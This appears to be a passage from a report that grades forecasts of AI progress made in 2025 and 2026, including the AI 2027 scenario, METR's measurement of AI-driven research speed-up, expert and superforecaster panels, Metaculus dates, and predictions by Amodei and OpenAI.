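The 65 percent figure depends on how the graders weighted the predictions. They averaged within categories first so that compute, the subject of 7 of their 15 numerical predictions, wouldn't dominate. A plain average gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The graders were scoring their own forecasts, and they used the harshest of the three methods.

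The grade for time horizons illustrates why a forecast needs to be fixed in advance. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's 2025 model. But the graph the group had published contained an error, and the horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown there. The 0.66 figure is a fairer test of what readers were told, though 1.04 is a fairer test of the model.

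Uplift got the worst score, 17 percent. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because AI Futures Project had changed its mind about the starting point. The group wrote the scenario before METR published the trial in which AI slowed developers down, so it now thinks its uplift estimate for early 2025 was too high. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6, and the group later decided that it had really risen from 1.1 to 1.35. Uplift would have risen almost as fast as predicted, by 0.25 instead of 0.3, but it would have ended only 0.05 above the scenario's starting point of 1.3, which is 17 percent of the predicted rise.

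In August 2026 the group raised its overall estimate to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's pace, with 75 percent as a working figure. Part of the increase may have come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the predictions about compute in late 2025. The rise from 65 to 75 percent therefore doesn't show that progress sped up by that much in half a year.

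#### Uplift and revenue as inputs

The group also now forecasts the arrival of the *Automated Coder*, an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It no longer estimates the date from time horizons alone, because nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough, and small changes to the assumed shape of the curve moved the date by years.

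Its favorite method now starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so the group assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's central guesses were that the uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would arrive at an uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028.

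The forecast date for an Automated Coder depends much more on the doubling time than on the uplift required. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, delays the date by only three and a half months. Shortening the doubling time from five months to three and a half brings the date forward to November 2027.

The doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Their answers imply that coding uplift went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The group expects staff to exaggerate, but argues that a constant exaggeration wouldn't change the doubling time. This argument fails if the exaggeration grows between surveys.

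The other new input is revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The group extends that relationship and then guesses how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easy to check and hard to inflate, and so far it has exceeded the scenario's projections, in which the leading company reaches $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year to over $40 billion by August. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how many chips a company has left for its customers, so fast growth is only indirect evidence about research.

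Kokotajlo was struck that he got about the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, because he chose the inputs before anyone calculated the results. But he chose them all based on one general picture of AI progress, and the group admits its members may have been unconsciously biased towards what they already believed.

### Is METR's figure ahead of the scenario?

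Three months after the group judged that progress was slower than in *AI 2027*, several readers of METR's assessment concluded that it was faster. According to thezvi, a twofold speed-up in October 2026 is several months ahead of the scenario. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, also calculates that the world may be a few months ahead, because the scenario doesn't reach that speed-up until early 2027.

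Both compare METR's benchmark ratio of 1.9 with the scenario's multiplier, which reaches 1.9 at the end of 2026, but the two numbers measure different things. The scenario's multiplier is how much faster *software* progress, meaning better algorithms and methods, is with AI than without it. METR's ratio is the change in the slope of benchmark scores from any cause, including larger training runs.

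Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models used to gain 13 ECI points a year, about 7 from software and 6 from training compute. If AI made software progress 1.9 times as fast and compute kept growing as before, models would gain 19.3 points a year, about 1.5 times as many. By this rough conversion, a multiplier of 1.9 in the scenario's sense would make the trend on METR's chart much less than 1.9 times as steep.

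Conversely, a slope 1.9 times as steep means 11.7 extra points a year. If AI caused 80 percent of them, as METR guesses, AI added 9.4 points a year to the original 7 from software. The software multiplier would then be about 2.3, which would put Anthropic further ahead of the scenario than Rodriguez and thezvi suggest.

The conclusion depends on the slope, which the philosopher Toby Ord has challenged. Rodriguez reports that Ord argues Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, Ord reads the same scores as showing progress about 1.4 times as fast. If AI again caused 80 percent of the rise, the software multiplier would be about 1.6, somewhat behind a scenario that reaches 1.9 two months later.

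Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores were only the part of the evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. Rodriguez also mentions that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. Naam, by contrast, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. It suggests that much of the speed-up came from faster growth in inputs such as spending, but doesn't establish how much AI contributed.

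The scenario's multiplier for 2026 was probably closer to the truth than most forecasts of the time, and closer than its writers thought in August. Whether it was too high or too low depends on a ratio that some careful people estimate at 1.4 and others at 1.9.

### Forecasts of the acceleration itself

#### Greenblatt and METR's staff

Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. In the spring, he estimated that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic's staff an uplift of about 1.6, though they reported a fourfold gain. Todd calculated that an uplift of 1.6 would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, which is consistent with Greenblatt's forecast.

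In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt also wrote that if he came to believe the fourfold figure, his median date for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to perhaps 1.3 years away. Few forecasters say in advance how far a specific finding would move their forecast, and his doing so makes his later revision easier to interpret.

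Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and calls METR's assessment a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. On METR's central figures, AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, well above the range he forecast. But he may have conceded too much. If Ord's figure of 1.4 is right and AI caused 80 percent of the rise, AI alone made progress 1.32 times as fast, almost exactly the 1.3 at the top of Greenblatt's range. That 1.3 is also within METR's own range, though near the bottom.

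METR's staff were also surprised. They had expected no substantial acceleration, but their forecast can't be scored because, as far as the published account shows, they hadn't put a number or a probability on it. Their surprise puzzled thezvi, who points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. In his view, anyone who made a large update in November had made a mistake before then.

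That criticism is a little harsh. The estimate of 1.5 was Anthropic's own and had little supporting evidence, and the company had said in April that AI was well short of doubling its pace. A cautious outsider could reasonably have waited for a second opinion. A fairer criticism is that the team should have written down its expectations before spending eleven weeks on the measurement. Kirgis and colleagues did this before their test of research agents, so readers could see which expectations had failed.

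#### Naam on level and rate

In September 2026, Ramez Naam argued that AI's abilities had risen but were not improving any faster. A one-time gain lifts a trend line without making it steeper. For example, a company that gains 15 points a year and then gains an extra 5 once will stay 5 points above its old line. A feedback loop should make the line steeper and steeper.

The public, industry-wide data mostly supported him. METR's time horizon was still doubling about as fast in November 2026 as it had since 2024. Among publicly released models, Mythos Preview could be seen as a single jump. The evidence against him came from Anthropic's unreleased models, which he could not have seen in September.

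In his November follow-up, he accepts that the public record shows an acceleration at Anthropic, though he attributes much of it to Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He still thinks extrapolations from benchmark scores overestimate what AI can do in real work. By his calculation, they now give an 80% horizon 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. He puts the overestimate in the original *AI 2027* scenario at more than a hundredfold.

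Even a large gap between benchmarks and real work would only delay the outcomes these forecasts predict, provided the gap stayed the same size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by about a year and a half. Naam's more important claim is that the gap grew between June and October. If it keeps growing, the forecasts are wrong about the level AI will reach on real work as well as when it will get there.

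Four months of data from one company can't establish that. OpenAI's agents also got much better at longer tasks between March and October, which the 80% horizon hardly reflects.

This disagreement is less about benchmark scores than about what they measure. Epoch AI observes the same about forecasters in general. Some who expect human-level AI to take longer don't predict slower gains on benchmarks, but think the benchmarks measure less of what matters. Grading their benchmark forecasts would miss their main disagreement with other forecasters.

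### Extrapolations that are still untested

Todd, the founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, has extrapolated from each of Anthropic's two indices. He estimates from the capability index that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own. He expects, based on Anthropic's automation data, that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and he considers near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The table lists these two dates with other forecasts for 2027.

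| Forecast | Who made it | Due | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes technical workers' output 2.5 times as valuable | Median respondent to METR's survey | March 2027 | A repeat of the survey |
| Automated Coder, if the pace stays at 75% of *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project | Mid-2027 | A company's choice between engineers and AI, which it may never have to make |
| Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | Benjamin Todd | Mid-2027 | The R&D Automation Index |
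| Near-full automation of that research is plausible | Benjamin Todd | End of 2027 | The R&D Automation Index |
| Superintelligence, with a chance of about one in three | Buck Shlegeris | November 2027 | No agreed test |
| AI is not meaningfully self-improving | *My AI Predictions for 2027* | End of 2027 | No agreed test |

Only Shlegeris gives a probability. The first, third and fourth forecasts have a usable measure, but Anthropic controls the measure Todd relies on and could change its definitions.

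Todd's earlier record is mixed. In the spring he listed five things to watch over the following three months, including whether the next big models would stay above trend and whether Anthropic's revenue would keep up its pace. He concluded that it was too early to call an acceleration, which was sensible given the evidence he had. But his estimate of the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was too high by a factor of two, and the new figure of 30 to 40 hours uses the same kind of conversion from index points to hours.

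Todd's dates for automation are less well supported, because Anthropic has published its index for only two months, February 2026 (under 1 percent) and August 2026 (26 percent). A straight line through 1 and 26 percent reaches 100 percent in February 2028. But shares often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 100 percent. The simplest such curve through the same two points passes 90 percent in February 2027. Todd's dates fall between those two dates.

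The index would be about 51 percent in February 2027 on the straight line and about 92 percent on the curve. If Anthropic publishes a figure for that month using the same definitions, it would show which forecast was closer.

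## Forecasts by expert panels, prediction platforms and companies

Todd's dates for automation are one person's extrapolation from two data points. Other forecasts combine the answers of hundreds of people, and some of these forecasts have begun to resolve. Laboratories have also made dated predictions about their own research, and the deadlines for two of these have passed.

### Who answers and how the answers become one number

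The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel consists of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

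For most numerical questions, each panelist gives a low estimate, a high estimate and a median, which is the value the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The institute then reports the median of these medians for each group. This single number leaves out a lot of uncertainty. About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

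The people who took part aren't representative of everyone the institute invited. For example, 8 percent of the experts who responded worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18 percent of those invited. The institute corrects for this by giving underrepresented groups more weight, which barely changes the results. But if the laboratory employees who knew most about unreleased models declined to take part, giving their colleagues' answers more weight wouldn't make up for the missing knowledge.

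Panelists earn more for accurate forecasts, under scoring rules like the squared-error method described in the previous section. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Few of the panel's published results concern the speed of AI research itself, but the institute worked with METR (2025) on a pilot survey about acceleration. In the survey, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted what would happen under several hypothetical conditions, so each forecast can be graded only if its condition comes true.

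### A benchmark with 15 problems

The panel's survey of November and December 2025 was about AI R&D, but many of its questions were indirect, such as how many junior staff technology companies would hire. The most direct question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score on its hardest problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

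A reader of that post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. The forecast of 14 percent therefore meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, its result is compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 58 percent. The forecast was too low, but a few lucky solutions could account for much of the gap. Luck also biases the score upward, because the best result counts even if later models do worse on new problems.

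### Forecasts of the time horizon

In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists forecast METR's 80% time horizon. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these medians:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
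| Year in which the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's median and close to the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left. Panelists could have anticipated some of this, since Anthropic had announced the model earlier in April.

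The experts' median looks like an extension of METR's original trend, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. If the horizon had doubled every four months, as METR had measured for recent models, it would have reached about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

The experts' later date implies a sharp slowdown. A horizon that grew from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in the middle of 2030 would have doubled about once every 34 months. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling about every 15 months. These are medians of separate questions, so it is possible that no single panelist expected such a slowdown. Even so, the medians are hard to reconcile with any of METR's measured trends.

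GPT-6 Astra may have already reached an 80% horizon of eight hours. In November, METR estimated its 50% horizon at about a working week. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about five times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for Astra, its 80% horizon is nearly 8 hours. This is a rough guess, partly because METR could give only a lower bound for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon.

METR's own staff expected faster progress. In an informal poll, taken when the best measured 50% horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, they gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Only 12 people answered the first question and 10 the second. Their answers imply a median of a little over 20 hours, or almost three doublings in about a year. One commenter on the poll thought this was far above the trend.

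The forecast was good, and if anything too low. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May, and Astra's figure of about 40 hours also exceeds the higher mark. But the staff had made their forecasts conditional on METR still reporting something like the same metric, and they put the chance of a clear answer at only about 60 percent. That caution was justified, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and the Astra figure comes from a revised set. It is therefore reasonably certain that the first forecast came true, but whether the second did depends on whether results from the revised tasks count as the same metric.

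Even so, the acceleration at Anthropic surprised METR's assessment team. Predicting the next model's score doesn't require knowing how much that model will speed up research.

### Two older sets of forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute also has results from a tournament it held in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely known. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity, who also predicted four AI milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

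| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Yet across all 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, so they didn't underestimate every new technology. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what the median superforecaster expected for 2024.

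The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't clearly beat a simple formula that extended each existing trend. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favors such a formula. The formula works less well when the trend itself changes, as METR's did in 2024.

A group with much higher expectations of AI was more accurate in forecasting benchmark results. In a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI helped analyze the results.

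| Measure | Level at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
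| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, including the one closest to AI research. They were somewhat too high on one and too low on the other two. Their largest error was on revenue, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that correcting that figure would have raised the forecast to about $19 billion at most.

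Survey respondents who expected powerful AI by 2030 made no better forecasts than those who expected it later. The whole group followed AI closely, which may have mattered more than what they expected in the long run.

### Why Metaculus dates moved later

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. About 1,800 people have forecast when someone will announce the first "general AI system". In 2023, The Decoder reported that the median forecast was October 2031, compared with 2057 a year earlier. The median moved to around the middle of 2030 after OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. It then moved later. In early 2025 it was July 2032, according to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and in February 2026 it was April 2033, according to Longterm Wiki. Benchmark scores rose quickly throughout this period.

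The definition is part of the explanation. The system has to pass a demanding Turing test, in which a human questioner tries to expose it as a machine, and reach set scores on tests of knowledge and coding. According to the Longterm Wiki, it also has to assemble a scale model of a 1970s Ferrari or something equivalent. A single system must do all of this, so the date depends on whichever requirement is met last. If a forecaster expects AI to meet the coding requirement in 2026 and the robotics requirement in 2032, faster progress in coding doesn't change her answer.

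Forecast dates can also move later just because time passes. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that such a system will arrive, her median is about six and a half years away. If a year goes by without one and she learns nothing else, the median is still six and a half years away, so her date is a year later. The move from July 2032 to April 2033 added nine months over about a year, so forecasters may have become slightly more optimistic about the pace.

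The drift has since partly reversed. Metaculus showed November 2030 in one reading from July 2026 and October 2032 in another, both earlier than the date it showed in February.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a different definition. It leaves out robots but requires AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Panelists predict when most of the panel will agree that this has happened. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 and, if they do, expects it in 2050. The median superforecaster's date is 2047. Because the definitions differ, comparing these dates with Metaculus's would reveal little about which group is more optimistic.

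Definitions that depend on other people's opinions are also easy to misread. In an earlier question, panelists predicted whether the panel would describe progress in 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected its account after readers objected.

### Amodei's 90 percent

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations on March 10, 2025, that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". In twelve months, he said, it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He expected programmers to still decide what the software should do, how its parts should fit together and whether the design was secure.

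Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, and the verdict depends on that.

| Whose code | By September 2025, the end of the six months | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All professional code | Almost certainly false: AI wrote half of Google's new code that fall | Google reached 75% in April 2026 |
| Code merged at Anthropic | False: about 50% in October 2025, by an outside estimate | Over 80% in May 2026 |
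| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Possibly true | Over 90%, by its leaders' estimate |
| Code merged by some teams at Anthropic | Probably true | Not reported separately |

The 50 percent estimate is from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which relies partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. It takes the most reasonable charitable reading of Amodei's prediction to be about code merged at Anthropic. On that reading, the company took more than twice as long as he predicted, even if its 80 percent figure for May 2026 leaves out some of Claude's code.

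Amodei gave no probability, so Redwood Research assumes that "three to six months" implied about a 65 percent chance of the prediction coming true within six months. His squared-error score would then be 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have received for answering 50 percent. The second part of his prediction is harder to grade because of the word "may".

He also described the outcome generously. In September 2025 he put the share at Anthropic at "70, 80, 90%". He later said the prediction was "absolutely true" within the company, but added that this applied to many teams, not all. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%". The company's own count four months later was over 80%. Some of the difference could come from how they counted, so a published count with a stated method is preferable.

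In a 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that AI had advanced about as fast as he had expected, give or take a year or two. A one-year error is small in a forecast about the next decade, but it is twice the longest period he allowed for reaching the 90 percent.

### OpenAI's research intern

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two goals: an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026, and a more capable automated researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, the company announced that it had met the first goal.

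OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the company planned to build an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks of a few days. The two descriptions are close, but "autonomous" suggests less supervision than "under human direction" does.

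The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so a system could meet it whether it completes one in ten three-day tasks or nine in ten. OpenAI published success rates only for tasks of up to eight hours. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed needed at least one human intervention, and tasks that take days probably need more help. These figures don't contradict the announcement, because an intern who needed help with most assignments could still be useful. The two rejected papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues don't contradict it either, because the questions in that test were open-ended.

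OpenAI based its announcement on its own measurements, which it calls preliminary, and cited no outside check. It also defined the goal and decided when to declare success. An outside group could test the claim by choosing a few dozen well-defined tasks that take researchers two or three days, agreeing on a pass mark in advance, and recording how much help the agents needed. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to say that OpenAI met its goal on time by a lenient definition. The 2028 goal will be harder to judge if the company doesn't set a success rate before then.

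### Which way the errors point

The broad panels mostly underestimated benchmark scores. Groups closer to AI development tended to make smaller errors, although the groups answered different questions. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster reports that new models in late 2025 exceeded his expectations, and that the next models exceeded them again even after he raised them.

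By contrast, people have overestimated how fast AI would change actual work. Amodei expected AI to write most code sooner than it did, and the economists and machine learning experts who made forecasts for METR's 2025 trial expected AI to save developers a lot of time, but it slowed them down. Forecasts of revenue were too low, however, and even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey predicted only about half the actual figure. Companies and developers may pay for AI well before it changes how much they get done, or they may see benefits that trials of single tasks don't measure.

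It is hard to draw a general verdict from so few results, because many of them have the same cause. For example, the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament all depended on how quickly language models improved, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters would look badly miscalibrated. If one surprise caused all four, the chance could have been as high as the lowest of the four probabilities, 2.3 percent, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the chance is 1 in 500 if the outcomes were independent and up to 1 in 12 if they had a single cause.

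The time-horizon and coding forecasts of 2025 and 2026 are somewhat better evidence, because they cover later models and were made by people who had already seen ChatGPT. But they still cover the same few laboratories and the same kind of easily scored task. They are a reason to raise a typical panelist's benchmark forecast for the next year or two, but a much weaker reason to raise that panelist's estimate of how much AI speeds up research, since none of the resolved questions measured that.

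Forecasters' short-term records may not help much in judging their long-term forecasts either. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030.
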